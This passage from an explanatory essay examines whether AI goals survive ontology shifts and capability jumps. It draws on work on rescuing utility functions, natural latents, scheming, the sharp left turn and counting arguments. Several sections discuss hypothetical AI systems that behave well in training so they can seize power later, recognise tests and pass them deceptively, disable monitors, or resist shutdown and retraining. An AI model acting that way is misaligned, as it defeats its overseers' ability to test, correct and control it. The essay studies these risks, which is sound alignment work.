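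Tegmark also compares AIs to people, whom natural selection shaped to pass on their genes. People who understand this still use contraceptives, and an AI that understood itself might likewise find its programmed goal banal and look for ways to subvert it. Yudkowsky answered that people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They evolved other desires, such as the desire for sex, and they act on those desires when they use contraception. He seems right about an AI with an explicit utility function. Tegmark's comparison could still fit a trained AI if training never gave it the goal its developers intended.

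They also disagree about which goals are safe from ontology shifts. Tegmark argues that, of the goals we can currently program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined. He sees no reason to think that pursuing any of these would ensure humanity's survival. Yudkowsky doubts that even these goals are safe, because current physics may be slightly wrong, and a goal stated in its terms would then need translating too. De Blanc's temperature agent supports Yudkowsky, since its goal was entirely physical.

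Yudkowsky expects that an AI would have to learn its values and would need a rule for reconnecting them to its model of the world whenever that model changed. He does not think this is easy, but he points out that people still know what it means for someone to be happy after discovering that brains are made of neurons. Tegmark accepts that the corridor arguably has a clear best solution, but he is much less sure that any behaviour would count as a solution if the goal turned out, under the new model, to have been confused from the start.

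### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value that instead. He imagines people who care about warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic ingredient of physics, or they could conclude that heat is real and consists of that motion. If they preferred warm summers to cold winters before the discovery, they will still prefer them afterward.

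Heat is an easy case because it has one natural translation. Particle motion explains why heat melts ice and why it flows from hot objects to cold ones, so the new concept covers everything the old one did. The rule gives less guidance if these people had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth. They could decide that both kinds of warmth are valuable, or that only the warmth of fireplaces had ever mattered. Arbital acknowledges that such cases need a more complicated rescue.

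The same thing happens with people's actual values. Someone who cares about persons, and then learns that minds consist of parts, has to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the relevant parts but not others. More neuroscience would not settle this, because two people could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much its interests matter.

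Yudkowsky presents his rule as advice about what an agent should do, not a prediction of what it will do. Someone confused about heat could become consistent by learning to value particle motion or by no longer caring about warmth. After doing either, they would not want to switch, so wanting to be consistent gives them no reason to prefer one over the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions of people who are still confused and who would rather not end up valuing nothing.

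An AI may have no such intuitions. The argument for goal-content integrity doesn't give it a reason to translate its goal either, because it would judge the translation by its existing utility function. If that function gives every world made of nuclei the same score, the agent gains nothing by making diamonds there, and adopting a new function that rewards them would change its goal. Its designers would have to build in the translation rule beforehand. De Blanc suggests that, before turning the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. They could only do this for models they could describe in advance, which might not include the ones a superintelligence would discover.

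Sometimes the best way to rescue a goal is to return to what people cared about before they adopted the mistaken theory. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or they could stop caring about warmth. They could also return to the feelings they had before the theory and connect those to particle motion, which Yudkowsky finds more appealing. For Tegmark's AI, going back would mean asking what its programmers had cared about when they talked about souls. An AI with only a soul-counting function couldn't answer that without access to the programmers or a record of their reasons.

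### When a concept is sure to carry over

If a goal is about something like heat, designers would want to know in advance that any better model will still contain that concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which this is guaranteed. It starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. A concept in the old model might therefore have no counterpart in the new one, even if both predict the same observations.

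Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations that both models predict in the same way, and let $\Lambda$ be a concept in the old model. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ give no further information about each other.
- Either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature is their standard example. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, either is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, neither gives any further information about the other.

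The proof assumes that the new model's concepts also account for everything the two observations have in common. $\Lambda$ can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and the new concepts must determine it. The guarantee also fails for any concept that isn't a natural latent. The new model could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its concept, so a concept is certain to survive only if it can be worked out from each of them separately. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

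This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between easy and hard rescues, at least for some goals. An agent that wants a region to be warm is more likely to keep its goal when its model changes than an agent whose goal depends on a concept specific to its old model. Wentworth and Lorell also mention evidence that different neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations, so concepts may often carry over in practice.

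But the guarantee is narrower than a designer would want. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. The two models must also agree in their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they may disagree about other things. A jump in intelligence could bring the agent to cases that the old model predicted badly or never covered, such as, perhaps, a lump of pure carbon-14. And the theorem shows only that the new model contains enough information to recover the old concept. For the goal to survive, someone still has to find the concept in the new model, and the agent still has to care about it.

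### Is a translated goal the same goal?

For heat, it seems reasonable to say that the goal survives. The new goal ranks every situation the old agent could have recognised in the same order as before, and the agent has only learned what the thing it wanted consists of. For carbon, there is no single answer. The old goal was incomplete, and the change in the agent's model forced the agent to complete it somehow. Three different goals match the old one's rankings wherever it had any, and none of them is a better candidate for the original than the others.

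Such gaps matter more when the agent is more capable. While carbon-14 is rare, it hardly matters how the agent values it. A superintelligence that found it slightly easier to make than carbon-12 might produce it in enormous quantities, and most of the value in its world would then depend on a question its designers had never considered.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks that a mind with a rigid utility function would be brittle when its model of the world changed. People get through such changes because they hold several perspectives at once, and their values can shift as they reconcile them. An AI capable of a sudden takeoff would have to do pioneering science, so Gillis argues that it would need to be open to changes in its values too. A dangerous paperclip maximiser would therefore drift to some other goal before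 it took over the universe. (*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes on to suggest that if minds do drift towards one final goal, it will be intelligence itself.)

His conclusion depends on the human way of coping being the only one, which he suggests but doesn't establish. People may not cope the way he describes, either. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai describes them as mostly keeping their old concepts and values and adding some rules of thumb for when to consult the new physics. Students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. An AI that worked similarly could use quantum theory to predict what its factory would do and a crude everyday concept of paperclips to judge the result. Losing a belief in God changes people's lives more often than learning quantum mechanics does, presumably because more of their goals involve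 God than involve particles. So a large scientific advance need not disturb a goal unless it affects the concepts the agent uses to state it.

It is hard to say how often that would happen. *Ontological Crises (2018)*, a blog post, points out that writers on this subject tend to choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The heat and corridor examples are both of this kind, and may make the problem look easier than it is.

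### Sudden and gradual shifts

A gradual shift is easier in one respect, because when each new model closely resembles the last, de Blanc's requirement that similar models should match almost exactly leaves little room for choice. Programmers who understood the previous model could probably follow the changes and answer questions about unclear cases. According to Arbital, they might avoid much of the problem in practice if they can read the updates fast enough or use an AI whose way of representing the world is known not to change suddenly.

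But a series of small shifts can settle a question about the goal without anyone noticing the question. Suppose that the carbon agent learns about protons first and decides that "carbon" means an atom with six of them. When it later discovers neutrons, it values carbon-14 at 1. If it had learned to weigh atoms precisely first, it might have decided that carbon means an atom of 12 units, and it would value carbon-14 at 0. An agent that learned everything at once and used the equal map would value it at 0.5. The agent starts with the same goal and ends with the same knowledge in all three cases, but the values differ, and the difference between the two gradual cases comes from the order of discovery.

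A single large shift would avoid this if the agent translated directly from its original goal, with all the new facts available. But the agent would have to translate many more concepts at once, and the programmers might understand too little of the new model to answer the agent's questions or check its translations. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* mentions that people might detect the resulting changes and fix them safely, or might not notice them until something had gone wrong. The changes would be especially hard to notice after a sudden jump, because the agent could treat every familiar case as before and behave differently only in cases that nobody had yet seen.

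## Is information about the goals lost in a sudden jump?

Either the new system or the people watching it could end up without information about the old system's goals, and one can happen without the other. Suppose a developer copies an AI, utility function and all, onto a computer a thousand times faster. The new system contains everything about the goal that the old one did. But people who couldn't read the utility function before still can't, and what they learned from watching the slow version may be a poor guide to the fast one. Now suppose the developer has a file that states the old AI's goal, but trains a successor without using the file. The developer knows the old AI's goal, but the successor may contain no information about it.

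Writers who worry about discontinuities are mostly concerned with how they affect observers. *Takes on Takeoff*, for example, lists ways a discontinuity could hurt alignment research. Techniques that worked before may stop working, earlier research may not carry over, and early success may leave people with a false sense of security.

The claim that the agent itself loses the information is harder to find. The closest version is in *Sharp Left Turn*, a post named after Nate Soares's term for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. In the post, training turns a loose collection of heuristics into a coherent agent because a coherent agent performs better, but nothing in the training gives that agent the goals the heuristics had jointly served. The post's author admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well.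 The post does not use information theory, so one has to reconstruct the argument about information using a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality.

### What a successor can inherit

Let $G$ be the old agent's goal, $R$ a record of that agent, and $G'$ the successor's goal. If the record is the only thing that connects the successor's goal to the old one, then:

$$I(G;G')\le I(G;R)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. So the successor's goal can carry no more information about the old goal than the record does. A more intelligent successor can extract more of the information in the record, but it can't exceed this limit.

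Suppose the old agent makes paperclips, but we don't know three things about its goal: whether the clips must be steel, whether clips beyond Earth count, and whether the agent should stop once people have enough. That gives eight possible goals, and if all eight are equally likely, it takes three bits to identify the right one. A copy of the agent's utility function contains all three bits.

Suppose instead that the developer trains a new system to imitate the agent's behaviour. The developer can answer the question about material from the record, because the factory stocked both steel and plastic, but can't answer the other two, because the agent never had a rocket and never came close to making enough clips. The record holds only one bit, so the successor has at most a one in four chance of ending up with the old goal, whatever training method the developer uses. The two missing bits would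 greatly affect what a superintelligence does, even though they never affected what the old agent did. Records of behaviour are likely to be incomplete in this way, since they cover only what the agent was able to do.

A copy of a program's code is a complete record, and so is a copy of a neural network's parameters, even if nobody can locate the goal in them. Giving the copy more time to think or better tools removes nothing from it. If the copy is trained further, each update may overwrite some information, and later updates can't recover it from the parameters alone. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a similar loss in systems that learn entirely from one reward, such as the original deep Q-learning agents. Their training kept only the information about the world that helped to earn that reward. Nobody could recover the rest from the finished system, even if it would have been useful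 for another goal.

The inequality has less force than it may seem to, because the record is rarely the only connection between the two goals. For example, developers may train both systems on the same human feedback.

Keeping the information is also different from keeping the goal. An upgrade could turn every paperclip maker into a pi calculator, every pi calculator into a sand counter and every sand counter into a paperclip maker. Anyone who knew this rule could work out an agent's old goal from its new one, so no information would be lost, but no agent would keep its goal. An upgrade that turned all of them into pi calculators would destroy all information about their old goals, but the agents that were already calculating pi would keep their goal. A successor could even store the old utility function as a fact about its predecessor without caring about it.

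The size of the jump does not appear in the inequality, so a successor only slightly more intelligent than the old agent loses just as much information about the goal if the developer trains it on the same record. Small steps help because they let people add to the record. When an intermediate system with the old goal first gets access to rockets, its developers can find out whether its goal includes making clips on the moon while they can still act on the answer. A jump would take the agent straight from the factory to a situation in which all three questions matter.

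### Evidence from weaker systems

For the observers, the argument has four premises:

1. Their evidence about the system's goal comes from a time when it was weaker.
2. More than one goal fits that evidence.
3. Those goals lead to different behaviour only once the system is more capable.
4. A sudden jump leaves no time for tests in between.

If all four are true, the observers can't tell from past behaviour which of these goals the more capable system will pursue.

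*Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AIs might behave well in training to get power later, gives a simple example of several goals fitting the same evidence. Developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, but only in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants gold things in general earns as much reward as one that wants gold coins. Pushing harder for high reward doesn't distinguish them, because both already get the maximum. The developers could tell them apart by adding gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training" because it uses situations in which developers can place the model. They can't test in the same way what a model would do once it had escaped their control.

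*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares this to trying out a co-worker called Bob as dictator. Before giving Bob the whole country, someone might make him the pretend dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it had a real chance to seize power, but that would test only an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick. In a later essay, *Giving AIs Safe Motivations*, Carlsmith says that the most fundamental problem in controlling what AIs want is that an AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options even though nobody can safely test whether it will.

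Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much the earlier evidence is worth. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a system wants to help people. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that it wants something else and will help people only until they can no longer stop it. After some evidence $E$, the odds between them are:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

If the observers start with equal odds and the system then does a thousand routine tasks well, the odds stay equal. The last fraction is 1 because the system would do these tasks well under either hypothesis, and it would still be 1 after another million of them.

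Now suppose the system passes through an intermediate stage where it could disable one of its monitors, and its developers watch whether it does. The chance that it leaves the monitor alone is 0.9 if $A$ is true and 0.3 if $B$ is true. If it does leave the monitor alone, the odds become three to one in favour of $A$, a probability of 75%. Each further independent test with the same probabilities and outcome multiplies the odds by three again.

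| Evidence | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand routine tasks | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One intermediate test passed | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three independent tests passed | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three tests passed, where passing one guarantees passing the others | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One intermediate test failed | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |

Real tests might not work this well. If a system with the hidden goal recognised them as tests, it would pass as reliably as a helpful one, and the observers would be back to equal odds.

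Observers keep what they learned about a system's goal before a jump. If they were 50% confident that its goal was to help people, they still are afterwards, but they have lost the chance to learn more just as their uncertainty becomes dangerous. They lose more if the goal itself may change. Suppose three independent tests have made them 96% confident, and the next upgrade has only an 80% chance of preserving the goal. The probability that the system had the goal of helping people and still has it is then about 77%.

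The argument also doesn't determine the starting odds. The four premises imply only that routine tasks can't raise observers' confidence in $A$. Observers who had good independent reasons to give $A$ a 90% probability would still give it 90% after a thousand such tasks.

The easiest premise to doubt is that the goals lead to different behaviour only at higher capability. An AI that would seize power if sure of success might make clumsy attempts when unsure. *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment* points out that developers could catch such attempts and learn from them. It adds that people have got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working on safer cases similar enough to the real one. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that engineers sometimes manage this, but only with a strong theory, and even a good theory can fail outside the range where people have tried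 it. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, apart from a few oddities such as a small error in Mercury's predicted orbit, but it would have failed for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

How closely the practice cases can resemble the real one depends partly on how abrupt the change is. With gradual progress, Bob could run a real town and then a province before anyone gave him an army. But he would still have the army for the first time one day. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* treats this first time as a separate problem from the change in conditions. With smaller steps, conditions change less each time, but a serious enough failure at the first dangerous step could leave nobody to try again.

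### An unknown goal may be an unchanged one

None of this shows that a jump changes the system's goal. In the calculation with equal odds, the system keeps one of the two goals throughout. If the hidden goal is the real one, the observers are in danger because the system still has it after the jump.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* accepts most of the observers' problem but denies that the agent loses its goal. Its author expects a sharp left turn to defeat alignment methods that rely on human feedback, and any method of reading an AI's internals that a deceptive AI could fool. But the author argues that an AI that already had a safe goal would protect it, just as people kept their values through the rise of civilisation, even though those values do not aim at spreading their genes as widely as possible. A very abrupt jump might even be better for the goal. An AI that escaped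 its training immediately could spend a billion subjective years correcting its own flaws within an hour, whereas training might damage the goal of an AI that changed more slowly.

The comparison with human values is shaky. One commenter objects that people from 500 years ago would, if put in charge of the galaxy, use it in ways that people today find cruel, and that they would be just as unhappy with today's choices. Another replies that most such differences are about how to achieve shared aims like safety and happiness. The author later softened the claim, suspecting that even two people alive today would probably arrive at different utility functions. Human history is also a poor model for a system that copies its own goal, because each generation must learn its values from what the last one did and said, which is closer to training a successor on an incomplete record.

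### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Observers may have evidence other than past behaviour. Bostrom argues that orthogonality does not make a superintelligence unpredictable, and he describes three ways to predict what it will do.

One way to predict a system's goals is from what its designers intended, if they are competent enough to make it stably pursue the goal they chose. A sudden jump doesn't undermine this prediction as long as the designers are that competent. That is a big assumption for a system whose goals come from training, and tests at intermediate levels of intelligence would be one of the main ways to check it. Still, knowing who built a system and why should affect our initial estimate of its goals.

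An AI copied from a human brain could also inherit that person's goals. A perfect copy would be a complete record of them in the sense of the data-processing inequality. But Bostrom worries that later enhancement could corrupt the copied motives, and any jump in intelligence is an enhancement.

Observers can also predict an AI's behaviour from convergent instrumental reasons, which apply to agents with many different goals. For example, almost any agent with a goal about the future has some reason to stay in existence to work towards it. Bostrom thinks these predictions become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons. A jump should therefore make the predictions more reliable. But they apply both to a system that wants to help people and to one that is only waiting until nobody can stop it, so observers can't use them to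 tell the two apart. The predictions could still help people decide what precautions to take without knowing what the system wants.

### Reading the goal from inside

If researchers could read a system's goal directly, they could better predict what it would do in situations that nobody can safely stage. The usual tool for reading a neural network is a probe. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes a probe as a simple function trained to predict something understandable, such as a feature of the network's environment, from the activity inside the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not be using it, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the output changes accordingly.

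*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies probes to a language model that has to reach a goal square in a grid with obstacles. The probes recovered the model's position, the goal's location and several steps of the model's plan from internal activity recorded before and after it reasoned about what to do. The model's behaviour held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing its difficulty, although irrelevant features that resembled goals could affect it.

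This is encouraging, but the researchers had set the goal themselves. They knew which square it was, so they could train their probes on correct answers and check the results. Nobody has correct answers like these for the terminal goals of a trained language model, if it has any.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) presents a more sceptical view. It reports an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each of which learned one of two tasks. The researchers trained both linear and more complicated classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers failed. The researchers conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

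The experiment shows only that the classifiers could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The weights did contain that information, because anyone could have found it out by running the network on a few examples. An observer with a complete copy of a superintelligence might likewise have the information about its goals but be unable to extract it, and running the superintelligence on a few examples would be much less safe than running one of these networks.

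Researchers can also measure how much a system has changed without knowing its goals. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes such a measure for models that improve themselves in repeated cycles. The measure compares each version with the original model instead of the previous version, so that noisy changes between cycles do not hide a slow drift. A sudden jump would allow only one comparison, which would be hard to interpret because a far more capable system should differ greatly from the original even if its goal is the same. Pu and colleagues note that the evidence on such drift covers only a limited sequence of updates. They regard longer sequences, in which systems also revise the method of improvement, as an open question.

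A jump would weaken evidence from the system's internals too. Researchers would have developed their probes on the old system, and the new one might represent its goal differently, particularly if its basic concepts had changed. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, people could apply what they learned from a mind before the jump to the mind after it only by relying on an untested theory of how minds change. Better probes would still help by giving people a better theory to start from.

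### Would the goals of a very capable system be random?

So far, training has appeared as one way for information about a goal to reach a successor. In *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* (2025), Mikhail Samin argues that this stops working once the system in training is capable enough:

1. A capable AI that knows it is in training will try to get as much reward as it can, because otherwise training will change it and it will not achieve its goals later.
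2. It will do this whether it wants paperclips, human happiness or anything else, so equally capable AIs will get the same reward.
3. Training favours whatever gets more reward, so it selects for capability and puts no pressure on goals.
4. The result is a very capable system with goals that nobody chose.

In technical terms, Samin says there is "zero gradient" on the goals of such a system. The gradient measures how the reward would change if the system's parameters changed slightly. Let $R(c,g)$ be the reward of a system with capability $c$ and goals $g$. Samin claims that in capable systems $R$ depends only on $c$. The reward would then carry no information about $g$, so developers couldn't use the reward alone to choose between goals.

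He allows that training might favour goals with short descriptions and that a different random starting point might produce a different goal, but he argues that developers would not know how to use either fact to get the goal they wanted. His argument also requires reinforcement learning on tasks where acting as an agent earns more reward. He concedes that it arguably doesn't apply to training that only rewards predicting text.

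By itself, though, a zero gradient is a reason to expect a capable system's goals to stay as they were when it became capable, because training isn't pushing them to change. Samin therefore also needs the claim that those goals won't survive the rest of training. He expects training to keep turning one agent into a better one, reusing some of its components and discarding others. The new agent would store its goals in different parameters, which no earlier training had shaped for that purpose. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have to control how training changed its parameters, and Samin thinks that might be much harder than behaving well to get reward.

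His evidence comes from networks that first memorise their training examples and later switch abruptly to a general rule. Researchers who examined such networks found that the general rule had been building up from the start, alongside the memorised answers. Samin infers that training may head towards a distant, better solution whatever the network is currently doing, though he says it is unclear how general this is. The inference to goals is weaker still, because a network that replaces memorised answers with a general rule is still solving the same problem. Training can therefore change how a network works without giving it a different aim.

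Not every goal would lead a capable AI to seek reward. An AI that cares only about the current training episode has no reason to protect itself from later changes. For an AI to scheme, Carlsmith says it has to understand its situation, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that getting reward now will give it or other AIs more power to serve its goals. An AI that just wanted gold cupcakes immediately would go for the cupcakes and lose reward, so training would tend to change that goal.

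Training may also favour some goals over others that lead to nearly the same behaviour. *Scheming AIs* mentions that some goals are simpler and some require less reasoning about why to seek reward. Even small differences in reward could matter if training is sensitive enough to them. This would make the resulting goals less random, but not necessarily closer to what people want.

A "random goal" is undefined until someone describes the process that produces it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the center along a radius is random, and 1/4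 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a related objection to inferring an AI's likely goals from the number of goals that would fit its training. They point out that the same reasoning would lead people to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Networks often generalise well, so counting possible outcomes must leave out something important about how training selects between them.

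Defenders of counting arguments reply that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable way of counting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers with a comparison to biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces them. One of the defenders agrees that counting is only a starting point and that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

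Samin explains how training selects, so the objections to counting don't refute him, but they leave his argument depending mostly on his claim that later training will replace a capable system's goals. If it doesn't, the system's goals could stay close to what they were when it first became capable enough to seek reward for strategic reasons, and developers would have had some influence over them until then. But Samin thinks such replacements could happen many times on the way to superintelligence. In that case, increasing capability in small steps may not help much, because a goal could disappear in one of the replacements even without a single large jump in capability.

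## Do goals learned in training carry over when capabilities grow suddenly?

A system's skills will probably carry over more reliably than the goals its developers meant to give it, but nobody has seen a jump large enough to test this, and some researchers expect the opposite. A trained network may also have no definite goal to carry over. Most arguments about goal preservation assume an agent that already has one, but training may produce only a loose set of tendencies that lead to good behaviour in familiar situations.

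### Tendencies instead of a goal

Suppose a shop trains a network to handle refunds. The network learns to be polite, agree with customers, approve small claims and pass large ones to a manager. These tendencies rarely conflict in training. Then the shop puts a far more capable version in charge of its whole budget, where pleasing customers and saving money constantly conflict. Nothing in the old network determines how much each aim matters. The new version could settle the conflict in many ways, and none of them would clearly count as keeping the old goal. The carbon agent had the same problem when it found that its goal didn't cover carbon-14.

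This weakens the argument for goal-content integrity. Omohundro's agent protects its goal because it compares possible futures by how well they serve that goal. A tendency to agree with customers doesn't involve that comparison, so a network made up of such tendencies might not resist changes to them. It might start resisting later, if greater capability came with a more definite goal.

Rewarding a network doesn't guarantee that reward will become its goal. A comment on Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that says it hates dogs, then denies saying so. Its trainers catch the lie and penalise the AI, which makes it less likely to lie in similar situations. It might have learned to be honest wherever a human would lie, or something much stranger. The penalty changed its behaviour without necessarily making it want to avoid penalties.

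*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goals broadly enough to cover some of these networks. A network's goal could be an explicit component that scores outcomes, or any less obvious representation that does a similar job. A network can then have a goal to a greater or lesser degree, and training could turn a system with only tendencies into one with a definite goal.

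### How one goal could take over

The post *Sharp Left Turn* suggests two ways a coherent agent might replace a collection of heuristics. One is an abrupt switch, in which training moves the network from its heuristics to a distant, more coherent solution, much as some networks switch from memorised answers to a general rule.

The other is competition inside the network. Some heuristics are slightly better than others at pursuing long-term aims, and if they earn more reward, each training update gives them more influence. Suppose one component starts with 1% of the influence, and each update raises its odds against the rest by 10%. Its share reaches about 10% after 25 updates, more than 50% after 49 and about 90% after 72. Each update is small, but the network ends up pursuing that component's goal instead of the balance of goals that developers saw at the start.

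The winning goal can't conflict much with the reward during training, or training would penalise the component that had it. The refund network is therefore unlikely to end up insulting customers, but it could come to prioritise their approval above everything else, because approval and good service went together in training. The post offers no experiment that shows a goal taking over in this way, so this remains a hypothesis.

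### Soares's prediction

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI will at some point become general enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably won't need training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without evolving to be rocket engineers. He calls this point the sharp left turn. The prediction combines three claims, any of which could be false:

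- The system's capabilities generalise far, so it performs well in areas very unlike its training.
- Its alignment, meaning the match between what it pursues and what people want, does not generalise with them.
- Methods that kept earlier systems aligned stop working.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The company teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine everything in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. It concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but the training to accept shutdown fails because staying in operation also helps with almost any goal.

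He is talking about intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which people have and chimpanzees don't. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, although that is one way a sharp left turn could happen. People became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the claim that people can't step in to prevent the transition or align the system during it. They might not notice in time, or might notice but fail to find a solution. The threat model doesn't require capabilities in different areas to improve together, or to improve in a sudden phase transition. A system could improve suddenly if one missing skill had been holding back many others. For example, a system that was already good at planning could use that ability far more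 effectively once it understood its own situation.

Developers who expected a sudden jump in capabilities could try to give the system a good goal beforehand and rely on the system to protect it. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* favours this approach because people would need to align only a system near their own level, not a superintelligence. But the system would have to be able to think about its goals before its other abilities jumped. This may be a modest requirement, since even people who aren't especially good planners can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. If every ability arrived at once, however, the system couldn't prepare for the jump. The plan also fails if the system protects a bad goal that its developers mistook for a good one.

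### Why goals might be left behind

Soares thinks that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and plan well. Those lessons have a simple logical structure, like the rules of arithmetic, so he compares good capabilities to a well that systems tend to slide into. These capabilities don't determine what a system uses them for, and Soares sees no similarly strong pull towards the goals that people want.

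Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky that "reality hits back" when a system makes predictions from a false belief. If the system expects a bridge to stand and the bridge collapses, it has evidence that it was wrong. But a system that wants paperclips can make billions of them without ever getting evidence that it should have wanted something else.

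*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at Goodfire AI, compares two small flaws in training. In one, an AI learns from an accidental pattern in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. It later uses this rule in code that models a suspension bridge in a storm. The code gives bad results, so the AI looks for the mistake and stops relying on the rule.

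In the other example, an AI learns to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the desire for dependence, but it can judge that desire only by its other desires, and it has no test like a failed bridge model to show which one was the mistake. It might get rid of the desire for dependence, get rid of the desire to seem nice, or combine them into something new.

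An AI could have an outside reference for its values if it wanted to have the ones its trainers intended. The Goodfire post accepts this but notes that someone would first have to instil that desire firmly enough to override the AI's other desires. This still seems more hopeful than trying to get every value right separately, because only one desire has to be correct. But an error in that desire would be as hard to correct as an error in any other.

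Training might even select against the intended goal. The Goodfire post imagines an AI with humanlike empathy that spends time wondering whether endless maths problems are the best way to do good. It could score worse than a stranger system content to do ten million problems in a row. Mistakes in training also do less harm to capabilities than to goals. If developers meant to train a model on weather data and used Spanish Wikipedia by accident, it would still learn something useful. But if they accidentally rewarded flattery instead of sincerity, it could learn the wrong value.

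### The evolution analogy

Soares's main example is human evolution, which Tegmark also used in his argument with Yudkowsky. Hunger helped apes spread their genes, but apes couldn't eat for that purpose because they couldn't reason about genes. People can reason about genes, but they haven't replaced their appetites with calculations of genetic fitness. Soares notes that clever people are often eager to have more accurate beliefs, but not to stop enjoying good food for its own sake.

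Quintin Pope, who also co-wrote the objection to counting arguments, argued in 2023 that human capabilities jumped because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, and that this reason doesn't apply to AI training. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reached the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

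On this account, human capabilities jumped because culture removed an enormous waste of learning. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than giving a model billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to its design. An AI therefore has no similar waste to remove.

Pope also rejects the analogy as evidence about goals. He regards people in prehistoric Africa and people today as separate training runs of the same learning system. Someone who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. That differs from training a system once and having its unchanged goals lead to bad behaviour in a new setting.

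He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AIs could do AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects alignment methods to keep working fairly well if one happens. He compared eight such methods with eleven recent advances in capabilities and didn't expect any of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the methods. For example, training on human ratings should still work if developers find a more efficient balance between a model's size and the amount of data it's trained on. He is less confident about methods that rely on details of a network's internal structure. Critics reply that these advances were all fairly small, and that the danger comes from large ones.

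Pope seems right that the evolution analogy gives little reason to expect ordinary training to produce a sudden jump in capabilities. But that doesn't show that goals would carry over if a jump happened for some other reason.

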